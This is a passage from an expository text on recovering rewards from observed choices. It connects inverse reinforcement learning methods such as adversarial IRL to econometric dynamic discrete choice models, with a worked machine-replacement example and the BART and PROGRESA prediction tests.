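Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state. A shaping term βh(s′) − h(s) must then be the same for every action, so if each action leads to one certain next state, h must be equal at all states that can follow the same state. If enough states share predecessors, h must be constant everywhere. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this argument. Their program trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from the program's own,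 using the score g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s). The researchers hope that g will be the reward and h will absorb the rest.

Kang shows that the guarantee holds only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has a deterministic outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact optimum. When outcomes are random, two actions can lead to different states with the same average h, so the argument may fail.

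The assumption that rewards don't depend on actions is false for the machine owner. If it were true, keeping and replacing would differ only in their outcomes. Those outcomes don't depend on the machine she has now, so she would replace good and worn machines at the same rate. Rawat and Rust say that such rewards are rare in economics, where most actions have a cost or a price.

### Watching choices in two environments

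Changing the transition probabilities changes which shaping terms leave behaviour alone. If the owner keeps the same rewards in a new environment, the true reward has to fit both records. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that they are different enough in the following sense. Write β₁ and p₁ for the discount factor and transition probabilities in the first environment, and β₂ and p₂ for those in the second. The condition is that

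β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) h₁(s′) − h₁(s) = β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) h₂(s′) − h₂(s)

can hold for every state and action only if h₁ or h₂ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, the original and altered rewards fit both records.

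Suppose the machine owner takes on lighter work, so that a good machine has an even chance of staying good when she keeps it. With her true costs, she would now replace 6.7 per cent of good machines and 64 per cent of worn ones. She replaces more of the worn ones than before because a new machine now lasts longer.

An analyst with both records and no invoices can recover her costs. Let x be the reward for keeping a good machine minus the reward for replacing it, and let y be the same difference for a worn machine. Let D be the value of a worn machine minus the value of a good one under the old work, and D′ the same difference under the new work. The inverted probabilities give

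x + 0.9D = 2.197 and y + 0.9D = 0 (old work)

x + 0.45D′ = 2.630 and y + 0.9D′ = −0.582 (new work)

The factor of 0.45 appears because keeping a good machine now leads to a worn one only half the time. The solution is x = 3.65, y = 1.45, D = −1.61 and D′ = −2.26. Applying the anchor equation to replacing then shows that D can be −1.61 only if a replacement costs the same in both states. So the four rewards are 0, −3.65, −2.20 and −3.65, plus an unknown constant that doesn't affect any decision.

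Some changes don't help identify the reward. If the record covers lathes and vans, and only the lathes move to lighter work, the rewards for the vans are as uncertain as before. A known change in the price of replacements doesn't help either, because the transition probabilities and β stay the same, so the same shaping terms still cancel.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a general framework for results of this kind. The rewards that fit a source of data equally well form a set, and combining sources leaves only the rewards in every set.

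Researchers can easily create two environments for a program, and sometimes for volunteers in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the method needs a change in environment that happened for reasons unrelated to the person's tastes. If an owner chose lighter work because she had grown tired of repairs, her rewards would differ between the two records. The owner must also know how fast machines wear under the new work, which may take several months to learn.

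### The discount factor

So far the analyst has known the discount factor β. If β is unknown, an anchor action is no longer enough to determine the reward. Suppose the analyst knows from invoices that the replacement cost is 3.65 and tries several values of β. Each row of the following table fits the owner's replacement rates exactly.

| β | Cost of running a good machine | Cost of running a worn machine |
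|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.84 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.20 |

If the owner ignores the future, running costs must be higher to explain the same replacements, as with the bus engines. The analyst therefore can't tell an impatient owner whose machines are expensive to run from a patient one whose machines are cheap to run.

In the bus study, the forward-looking model fitted better than the short-sighted one only because Rust restricted the shape of running costs. If he had allowed a separate cost at each mileage, both models would have fitted the data perfectly.

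We can learn β from a change that affects future rewards but not the current one. Suppose that in randomly chosen months the dealer offers a rebate worth 1, which he pays a month after the purchase. The offer doesn't affect this month's reward, but it raises the value of replacing by β, which is zero for an owner who ignores the future. When σ is 1, the log-odds of replacing also rise by β, so if they are 0.9 higher in the months with the offer, β is 0.9.

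*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) analyses assumptions of this type, called *exclusion restrictions*. The analyst assumes that some action has the same immediate reward in two states. Given an anchor action, any difference between those states in the log-odds of choosing this action over the anchor must come from differences in expected future rewards. Each restriction therefore gives an equation in which the discount factor β is the only unknown.

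The equation can have several solutions. If the dealer pays the rebate of 1 after a month but charges a fee of 1 a month after that, the log-odds rise by β − β². If the observed rise is 0.09, β could be 0.9 or 0.1. A very patient owner hardly responds because the rebate and the fee nearly cancel, and a very impatient one because both are in the future. Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite but warn that, contrary to a common belief, one restriction doesn't always leave a single value of β.

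They also show that, unlike an anchor, these restrictions can conflict with the data. In the example with the fee, β − β² is at most 0.25, so a rise of 0.4 would show that some assumption was wrong. The owner might not have noticed the fee, or the dealer might have made the offer in months when she was already likely to buy.

People may also be *present-biased*, meaning that they multiply all future rewards by an extra factor b, below 1, in addition to the usual discounting. A rebate of 1 is then worth bβ if it comes next month and bβ² if it comes in two months. The response to the one-month rebate identifies only the product bβ, but dividing the response to the two-month rebate by it gives β. If the log-odds rise by 0.63 for the one-month rebate and by 0.567 for the two-month rebate, β is 0.9 and b is 0.7. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*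 (2025) confirms that identifying two discount parameters requires at least two exclusion restrictions. The restrictions must also apply in the right period. In a three-period model, restrictions on second-period rewards identify only the product bβ, because just one future period remains.

Differences in patience between people can also help determine the rewards. The theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch covers two people with the same rewards and different discount factors, if the analyst knows both factors. Suppose a second owner has the same costs as the first but ignores the future. She replaces 2.5 per cent of good machines and 19 per cent of worn ones. In each state, her log-odds of replacing are 1.45 lower than the first owner's, entirely because the first owner cares about the future. Dividing 1.45 by the first owner's discount factor, 0.9, shows that a good machine is worth 1.61 more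 to the first owner than a worn one. This is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

Rawat and Rust report a stronger result by Yao and colleagues (2024), that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. This can't hold in every decision problem, and it fails for the two-state machine. Whatever an owner's discount factor, these costs make her log-odds of replacing 2.20 higher for a worn machine than for a good one. Each additional owner therefore adds only one new number to the record and one unknown, her own β, so the unknowns always outnumber the recorded numbers. The approach also assumes that people who differ in patience have the same rewards, which is more plausible for programs than for people.

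Most analysts choose a value for the discount factor β before estimating the reward. An interest rate can suggest β when the decision-maker is a company, but it is a weaker guide to how a person weighs next year against this one.

### The scale of the shocks

The choice probabilities depend on Q only through Q/σ. Doubling σ and every reward also doubles every Q, so the probabilities stay the same. Choices therefore can't determine σ separately from the scale of the rewards, and fixing σ at 1 just chooses the unit for measuring rewards.

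For the same reason, inferred rewards don't show which of two people cares more. If a second owner's estimated costs are all half as large as the first's, she may care half as much about costs, or her shocks may be twice as large.

The choice of σ matters once the analyst brings in a reward measured in other units, such as dollars. Suppose invoices show that a replacement costs $3,646. If σ is $1,000, this cost is 3.65σ, and the inferred running costs are zero for a good machine and about $2,200 for a worn one. If σ is $500, the replacement cost is 7.29σ, and the running costs become about $1,820 and $2,920. Both sets of costs fit the record. To use a price in dollars, the analyst needs one more fact, such as Rust's assumption that a new engine has no running cost, or the owner's response to a known change in price.

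## Which predictions survive a change in circumstances

The three tables of costs in the last section fit the machine owner's record equally well, so any of them can describe her present behaviour. They also lead to the same predictions for some changes in circumstances. Suppose a new tax adds 1 to the cost of every replacement. If the analyst subtracts 1 from each reward for replacing and solves the soft Bellman equation again, every table predicts that she will replace about 32 per cent of worn machines instead of 50, and about 5 per cent of good ones instead of 10.

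Suppose there is no tax, but the owner must hand the machine in tonight, whatever she does today. She therefore compares only today's rewards. The true costs are 3.65 for replacing a worn machine and 2.20 for keeping it, so she replaces it with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.45)), or 19 per cent. The table that assumes keeping is free gives 63 per cent, and the logarithms of the choice probabilities give 50 per cent.

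The table below adds two more changes. In one, the analyst multiplies every reward for replacing by 1.5. In the other, the machine does the lighter work from the last section, so a good machine has an even chance of staying good when she keeps it.

| Predicted replacement of worn machines | Invoices fix the replacement cost | Keeping assumed free | Logarithms of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
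| No change | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Surcharge of 1 on replacing | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewards for replacing multiplied by 1.5 | 19% | 54% | 43% |
| Lighter work | 64% | 44% | 50% |
| Machine handed in tonight | 19% | 63% | 50% |

### Why the last day is different

The three tables differ by shaping terms, which change today's reward by an amount that later rewards cancel. Compared with the true costs, the second table raises today's reward for replacing, relative to keeping, by 1.98. It also lowers the value of having a good machine tomorrow, rather than a worn one, by 2.20, or 1.98 after discounting. On an ordinary day these two changes cancel. If the machine is returned tonight, there is no loss tomorrow to offset the extra 1.98, so the log-odds of replacing rise from −1.45 to 0.53.

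The third table fails in a simpler way. It sets the value of every state to zero, so its rewards already include whatever the future contributes to the owner's ordinary choices. Its predictions therefore stay the same when the future is removed or when machines wear out at a different rate.

An analyst who could observe such last days would learn which table was right. The log-odds of replacing a worn machine are −1.45 on a last day and 0 on an ordinary one. The difference is what the owner gains from having a good machine tomorrow, so 0.9 × [V(good) − V(worn)] = 1.45. A good machine is therefore worth 1.61 more than a worn one. The formula that recovers rewards from values then gives 0, −3.65, −2.20 and −3.65, plus an unknown constant. The short-sighted owner in the last section supplied the same information, but only if two people had the same costs. That assumption isn't needed here because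 both records come from the same person.

The owner's choices on the last day would provide a check, since she should then replace 2.5 per cent of good machines. The method requires her to know that it is the last day and not to care what condition the machine is in when she returns it. If the leasing company charges for wear, the future still affects her choice. In a problem with more states, the actions must also lead to sufficiently different next states.

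The unknown constant does not affect the predicted choices as long as the owner has to keep choosing between the same two actions, but it can if she is also able to close the workshop and receive nothing from then on. With the true costs, a good machine is worth −13.43, so she would rather close. Adding 2 to every reward raises that value to 6.57, and she would rather stay open.

### What the record determines without an anchor

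In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) derive conditions under which all the rewards that fit the observed choices predict the same behaviour after a change to the decision problem. The conditions cover almost any such change. When they hold, the analyst doesn't need to know which of those rewards is right.

Their explanation starts from the difference in value between always taking one action and always taking another, which the record determines even without an anchor action. For the owner of a good machine, never replacing is worth 16.68 more than always replacing, as calculated earlier. All three tables give this same difference, although they assign different values to the two policies.

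| Value, starting with a good machine | Invoices fix the replacement cost | Keeping assumed free | Logarithms of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replacing | −19.78 | 0 | −6.34 |
| Always replacing | −36.46 | −16.68 | −23.03 |
| Difference | 16.68 | 16.68 | 16.68 |

The corresponding difference for a worn machine is 14.49. Given β and the transition probabilities, these two differences are enough to calculate both of the owner's replacement rates.

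When β is 0.9, a surcharge of 1 in every period has a discounted total of 10. It therefore raises the first difference to 26.68 and the second to 24.49, whichever table the analyst uses. This is why a known addition to the reward has the same predicted effect under every reward that fits the observed choices.

Multiplying the rewards for replacing by 1.5 lowers the value of always replacing by half its magnitude. The drop is 18.23 in the first table, 8.34 in the second and 11.51 in the third, so the new differences vary across the tables. In the second table, the change even makes the owner replace worn machines more often, because the reward for replacing one was already positive.

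If an invoice shows that a replacement costs 3.65, a 50 per cent increase adds a known 1.82, and all three tables predict 19 per cent. A percentage change is a problem only when the analyst doesn't know the original cost. The addition must be known in units of σ, so the analyst must first convert a tax set in dollars.

The same issue affects Rust's demand curve for engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices alone don't determine the curve if each point on it represents a percentage rise in the cost of replacement, as when mechanics' wages go up. Rust could draw the curve because he had restricted the form of the costs, so his forecast is only as reliable as those restrictions.

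### Changes to rewards, transitions and options

An analyst can test whether a prediction survives a change by checking that the shaping terms still cancel afterwards. They do if the analyst adds known amounts to the rewards, multiplies every reward by the same number, or adds the same amount to every reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among changes that multiply rewards and add to them, only these and their combinations have effects on behaviour that can be determined whatever the transition probabilities are. For any other such change, the analyst has to check whether the transitions in the data meet certain conditions, which are usually restrictive.

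Economists sometimes ask how one group would behave if it had another group's preferences, for instance to measure how much of an employment gap is due to preferences. Choice data determine the answer if the analyst replaces the rewards of every action and both groups face the same transition probabilities. The data don't determine the answer if the analyst replaces the reward of only one action, such as the cost of entering a market.

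Data on choices generally don't determine the effects of a change in transition probabilities. An exception is a change in conditions that the decision-maker can't influence. Suppose a firm's profit depends on demand, and the analyst can calculate that profit from prices and quantities. The data then determine the effect of more volatile demand, even if they don't determine the costs of entering and leaving the market, provided that those costs don't depend on demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the data do determine most published predictions of this kind, if the assumed form of the reward is right.

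The analyst can determine the effect of removing an option when the remaining actions keep their rewards and transitions. Adding an option is harder because the record contains no choices of it, but the analyst can still determine its effect if it is a known mixture of existing options. For example, a dealer might offer the machine owner a contract under which he replaces her machine with probability one half, at half the usual expected cost. The contract's reward and transitions are averages of those for keeping and replacing the machine. A repair that only partly restored the machine would lead to a new state, and the analyst would need outside information about that state.

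### Behaviour can be predictable when welfare is not

Under all three tables, the surcharge lowers the owner's expected value by 2.87 if her machine is good and by 3.12 if it is worn. In general, the effect of a known addition is the same under all three tables.

For other changes, welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. Suppose every reward doubles while the shocks stay the same size, as might happen if the owner used two identical machines and always replaced them together. All the tables predict that she will replace 58 per cent of worn machines and 1.6 per cent of good ones. But for an owner who starts with good machines, the first table implies a loss of 18.4, the second a gain of 1.4 and the third a loss of 5.0. Doubling the rewards also doubles the shaping terms, which still cancel in every comparison between actions but not when her value before the change is compared with her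 value after it.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that determined behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for determined welfare. One further condition that suffices is that some action keeps its old transitions and, apart from known additions, its old reward. That action then serves as a reference point for comparing the two situations. A government may thus need weaker assumptions to predict how many people will take up a subsidy than to predict how much better off they will be.

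### Firms and farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that enters and leaves a market as demand changes, to see how large the errors could be. The firm's true entry cost was 9, its fixed cost of operating was 5.5, and it received a scrap value of 10 when it left. Data on such costs are rare, so researchers commonly assume that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero, and either assumption fits the firm's choices perfectly.

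| | True costs | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

A firm that expects no scrap value has less reason to enter, so the model in the second column can explain how often firms enter only if they are paid 0.5 for entering. Cutting this negative entry cost by 10 per cent reduces the payment, so the intended subsidy acts as a tax. The model in the third column overstates the profit from operating, so it can explain why firms ever stay out or leave only with a huge entry cost and a scrap value of 120. Cutting that entry cost by 10 per cent amounts to a very large subsidy.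 With the true costs, a 10 per cent cut equals the subsidy of 0.9.

These costs are invented, but the same problem appeared in real data on whether American farmers planted crops. The usual estimate assumes that leaving land out of crops has no cost beyond the observed returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this estimate with one that used land sale prices to measure the value of owning a field, and rejected the zero-cost assumption. Under both estimates, cropland would grow in the long run by 0.57 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in crop returns. The theory predicts this agreement, because a change in crop returns affects only the part of the reward that the data determine.

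The two estimates gave opposite predictions for a measure resembling a fertiliser tax, which raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of leaving land fallow for a year. Cropland rose by 32 per cent under the usual assumption but fell by 16 per cent with the sale prices. The usual assumption implied that planting cost $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year without one. The benefit of fallow was therefore negative, so the tax lowered the cost of replanting, as a subsidy would. With the sale prices, the two planting costs were $1,229 and $1,119, which are much easier to believe, though the comparison assumes that land prices reflect what fields are worth to the farmers who work them.

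### Reporting a range

When the record doesn't determine an answer, the analyst can report every answer consistent with it. On the machine's last day, the record alone allows any replacement rate between 0 and 100 per cent. If the analyst assumes only that running a worn machine costs at least as much as running a good one, the rate for worn machines can't exceed 63 per cent. If she assumes that replacing a worn machine costs at least as much as replacing a good one, perhaps because dealers pay less for it in part exchange, the limit falls to 19 per cent. This second assumption rules out two of the three tables without requiring her to know any of the costs.

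*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for larger problems. A computer searches through the rewards that fit the data and satisfy the chosen restrictions to find the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest. The paper also gives a way to calculate confidence intervals that allow for sampling error.

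They applied the method to a 2007 comparison of three export subsidies by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout, who had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. The ranking held under weaker versions of some of the original restrictions, but it depended on the assumption that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could give the highest return. A government choosing among the subsidies would therefore need to find out whether the amount firms recover varies with circumstances.

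### Matching the data to the use

In machine learning, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* states the same problem in general terms. It groups rewards that fit the same data equally well, and also groups rewards that give the same result in a particular use. Skalse and colleagues count the data as sufficient for a use when rewards that the data can't distinguish always give the same result in that use.

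With complete records of softmax choices in one environment, the analyst can find the best policy for that environment and calculate how much better it is than another, because shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. But the data aren't enough to calculate the value of a single policy or predict behaviour under new transitions.

Less informative data support fewer uses. A record that shows only the best action in each state, and not how often the others are chosen, can't distinguish a reward from one twice as large, but it is enough to find a best policy in the same environment. Processing the data further doesn't help, because anything calculated from them leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the data do.

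The framework also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which adds an ambiguity beyond shaping. Suppose a kept machine has an even chance of staying good or wearing. A reward of 0 in either case has the same average as a reward of 5 if it stays good and −5 if it wears, so the two rewards lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues call replacing one such reward with the other *S′-redistribution*. If the chance of wear rises to 90 per cent, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages −4. Inferring a reward for each transition therefore requires more information than inferring only the average.

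### Transfer in machine learning

A program that has inferred a reward from demonstrations may have to use it in a different body or building. Machine-learning researchers call this *transfer*, and it is the same problem as predicting the owner's choices under lighter work.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning*, a widely used method of imitation that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, produces no reward that could transfer. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability that each pair of state and action came from the expert rather than the program. The program then changes its policy to collect pairs that look like the expert's. If a pair makes up a share e of the expert's data and a share q of the program's, the best estimate of that probability is e/(e + q).

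This estimate works as a reward during training, but it depends on how often the expert reaches each state, and therefore on the environment. A state that the expert values highly but can rarely reach may get a low score. Once the program matches the expert, e equals q and the estimate is one half for every pair. The finished discriminator therefore rewards every action equally and can't be used to train a second program.

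Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning keeps a usable score. It writes the discriminator's estimate as

exp(f) / [ exp(f) + π(a | s) ]

where f is the score and π is the program's own policy. When the program matches the expert, the estimate must again be one half, so f equals log π(a | s). With no restriction on f, the method therefore ends with the third of the machine owner's tables, which fits her behaviour perfectly and predicts that she will never respond to a change in transitions.

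To avoid this, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) splits the score into a reward g(s) and a shaping term βh(s′) − h(s). Suppose a different owner gets replacements free and pays 2.20 whenever she starts a period with a worn machine. She replaces 88 per cent of machines, whatever their condition, to avoid the cost next period. If the logarithms of her choice probabilities are used as her rewards, they imply that she would do the same on the last day. In the split score, the shaping term accounts for her preference for replacing, and g is 2.20 lower for a worn machine than for a good one. Since g is the same whichever action she takes, it correctly predicts that she will replace half of the machines on the last day.

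This owner's problem meets the method's conditions described in the last section, but the original owner's doesn't, because she has to pay for replacements. No choice of g and h can reproduce her replacement rates of 10 and 50 per cent.

One of the transfer tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The program inferred a reward from an intact ant running forwards, then used that reward to train an ant with two disabled legs, which had to find a new way of moving. Fu and colleagues report that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones in tests of this kind. The task suits the method because the ant's position and speed are almost enough to judge how well it runs forwards. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the actions themselves are costly, as they are in most economic applications.

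Later work used data from several environments instead of restricting the reward. Rolland and colleagues studied when such data are enough to train a program for a new environment, even if they don't determine the whole reward. The data are enough if every reward that fits all the recorded environments leads to the same behaviour in the new one. In the earlier example of lathes and vans, we could use the records to predict how the owner would treat her lathes under a third kind of work, even though the rewards for the vans remained unknown.

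These results assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. In 2024 Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour showed that, with a finite record, two environments must differ by a sufficient amount, not just by any amount. The machine owner's two kinds of work show why. Let q be the chance that a good machine stays good under the lighter work. The equations in the last section give the difference in value between a worn and a good machine as a combination of log-odds divided by 0.9q. An error of 0.1 in that combination produces an error in the difference of 0.22 when q is 0.5 and 2.2 when q is 0.05. The second error is larger than the difference the analyst is trying to measure.

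## How well the models predict: field experiments and prediction contests

A structural model's good fit to the data used to estimate it is weak evidence for the model. Economists often adjust a model until it fits, as Todd and Wolpin (2002) point out in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*. A harder test is whether the model can predict something it was not fitted to, such as how people travel after a new railway opens.

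### A new railway in San Francisco

In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway called BART. McFadden used it to test his random utility model on a form of transport that nobody had yet used. His team surveyed commuters before the trains ran and interviewed them again in 1975. The model treats each trip to work as a one-off choice, so the study tested rewards and taste shocks but not planning ahead.

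Train (1977) describes the model in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*. He fitted a logit formula to the choices of 771 workers, who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The reward depended on the cost of the trip relative to the worker's wage, the minutes spent driving, riding, walking and waiting, and facts about the household, such as how many cars it had. The estimated weights implied that workers would give up 2.4 minutes' wages to avoid a minute of walking, but only 0.9 minutes' wages to avoid a minute on the bus.

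To forecast the use of BART, Train described each journey by the same features: the minutes spent walking, waiting and riding, and the fare. He assumed that unmeasured features, such as comfort and safety, were the same as for the matching bus journey. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, he could then add the new options to the old formula.

McFadden published these shares of journeys to work in ACCESS Magazine (2002):

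| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART was 15 per cent. But McFadden admitted that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

Train's paper shows how large the second error was. His first forecast allowed people to reach BART on foot, by bus or by car, and predicted that BART would get 12.3 per cent of journeys. The actual share was 6.8 per cent. The model predicted that 7.5 per cent of workers would walk to a station, but only 0.6 per cent did. Train then removed the walking option from the model, along with the four people who had chosen it, and repeated the forecast. The new predictions match McFadden's in every row. The famous 6.3 per cent therefore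 seems to come from a comparison made after Train knew which option the model had predicted badly. His first forecast missed by 5.5 percentage points, only a little better than the official forecast.

The logit model overpredicted the use of public transport by 37 per cent. Train considered the red bus problem as one possible cause, since the model might have assigned too many travellers in total to five similar kinds of public transport. Two models without independence of irrelevant alternatives still overpredicted use by 35 and 22 per cent, so the problem explained only part of the error.

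He found stronger evidence that something unmeasured discouraged people from walking to BART. When he refitted the model to data from after BART opened, this option had a significantly lower value than its times and costs implied. The 1975 data also understated how far people walked to buses, because they came from a plan for the 1980 network that included extra bus lines. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data, although the network had hardly changed since.

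### School subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families to keep their children at school. Payments rose from 70 pesos a month in the third year of school to 255 for girls and 225 for boys in the ninth. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to be controls. Todd and Wolpin used the experiment to check a model they had estimated only on families who had not received a subsidy, including families in the treated villages before payments began. The figures below come from their working paper, which was later published as Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

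#### Learning about a subsidy from wages

School was free, so fees didn't vary in the data and couldn't be used to estimate the effect of a subsidy. But children in these villages could work, so going to school meant giving up a wage.

Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that has one child and considers only the present year. Schooling is worth α pesos to the parents on average, plus a normally distributed taste shock with scale σ, and the child could earn w by working. The probability that the child goes to school is

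P(school) = F((α − w)/σ)

where F is the normal distribution function. A subsidy of b changes this to F((α + b − w)/σ), which is exactly the effect of lowering the wage by b. Suppose that half of children attend where they could earn 8,000 pesos a year, and 65 per cent attend where they could earn 6,000. If families in the two places are otherwise alike, a subsidy of 2,000 pesos in the first place should raise attendance to 65 per cent.

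This assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages, but they might instead regard the subsidy as money for the child. Todd and Wolpin say that Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago let subsidies and wages have different effects in a study of the same programme. That required data from after the subsidy began, which meant giving up the strict test.

#### The full model

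In the full model, a married couple decides every year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. The couple's reward depends on how much the family consumes, how many children it has, how much schooling the children have completed, and how many are at home to help. School is less attractive if the nearest secondary school is far away or the child has fallen behind. Families can't save or borrow.

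In Todd and Wolpin's model, the couple looks ahead until the wife is 59. With three possible outcomes in each of 30 fertile years (no birth, a boy or a girl), there are more than 200 trillion possible family histories, even before counting schooling. They therefore solved the problem at 2,500 states for each year and used regression to approximate the values at the other states.

They also allowed for three types of household whose tastes and incomes differ permanently, which relaxes the assumption that all unobserved influences are new each year. The largest type made up 56 per cent of households, and about 85 per cent of its children aged 12 to 15 were at school. In the next largest, 37 per cent of girls and 50 per cent of boys that age were at school. The analyst doesn't observe a household's type, so the likelihood averages over all three.

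The sample contained 1,362 landless households in control villages and 1,949 in treated villages. To simulate the programme, Todd and Wolpin added the payment to a family's income whenever a child attended school, then solved the family's decision problem again. They had already used child wages to estimate the conversion between pesos and the other parts of the reward.

#### Predicted and observed attendance

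The table gives attendance in the treated villages in 1998, the first school year with payments.

| | Children | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 223 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 262 | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 161 | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 190 | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 66 | 58.7% | 51.5% |
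| Boys aged 13–15, behind but finished primary school | 96 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

The first four predictions are very close, but they overstate the model's accuracy. The model predicted too little attendance without the subsidy. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted 61.8 per cent for girls aged 12 to 15 and 68.8 per cent for boys, but the actual figures were 66.5 and 72.5 per cent. For boys, it also predicted too large a rise from the subsidy, and the two errors cancelled.

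The effect of the subsidy is a better test than the level of attendance. The model predicts that the payments raise attendance by about 12 percentage points for both sexes. The experiment gives three estimates of this effect. For girls, attendance in the treated villages was 7.9 points higher than in the control villages and 11.5 points higher than a year earlier, and subtracting the change in the control villages from the second figure gives 10.3. For boys, the same three estimates are 3.8, 6.8 and 3.1. The model therefore predicted the effect well for girls, but its prediction for boys was at least 1.8 times the observed effect.

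The experiment isn't precise enough to show how large the second error was. If we treat the children as independent, a 95 per cent interval around the boys' 3.8 points runs from about −4.5 to 12. Todd and Wolpin also note that when families with land are included, the experimental effects are similar for boys and girls. The boys in their smaller sample may have been unusual.

Among children who worked, the model also overpredicted average wages, by about 10 per cent for boys and 28 per cent for girls. This error is more worrying, because the forecast depends on wages.

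#### Programmes that Mexico did not try

A randomised trial measures the effect of the programme that the government ran. The model can compare it with others.

| | Schooling completed by 16, girls (years) | Boys (years) | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Original subsidy | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Larger payments from the sixth year only | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
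| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing the ninth year | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, with no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

Most children complete the early years anyway, so moving that money to later years increases schooling at slightly lower cost. With the bonus, more children finish the ninth year, but fewer finish primary school than with no subsidy. Families seem to concentrate on the children most likely to earn the bonus.

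These forecasts have less support than the ones for 1998, which started from each family's actual circumstances. The long-run forecasts simulate everything from the couple's marriage onward. When Todd and Wolpin used this method to predict attendance before the subsidy, the predictions for children aged 12 to 15 were 6 to 10 percentage points too low. The forecasts also hold wages fixed. If child wages rose by 25 per cent because fewer children worked, girls would keep 85 per cent of the predicted gain in schooling and boys only 69 per cent.

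### Pensions, careers and serial fiction

The Mexican study doesn't report how well a simpler model would have predicted, so it can't show that modeling people as looking ahead was essential to the forecast. Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier tests that did include a rival model.

Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. A forward-looking model estimated on data from before the offer predicted the departures better than a probit model, which is like a logit model but with normally distributed shocks. The worker's decision was sequential because staying another year changed the pension available later.

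Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin (1997) got a more mixed result when they fitted a model of occupational choice to young men up to age 26 and forecast their work at 27 and older. The structural model did better than a non-structural one for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs. A version in which the men ignored the future gave implausible forecasts. But occupations change steadily with age, so several models that include this trend may forecast about equally well.

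Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serial fiction applies the same approach to a much richer reward. As Rawat and Rust describe it, a neural network uses an episode's text to compute the reward for reading it, and the free option to stop fixes the level of that reward. The researchers can then simulate other prices. These forecasts are relatively safe because a price adds a known amount to the cost of reading on. A reading platform could check them directly by charging randomly chosen readers different amounts.

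### Predicting choices between gambles

Some of the most accurate predictors of human choice don't infer a stable reward. Two questions from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory show why that can help. Most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But most also prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

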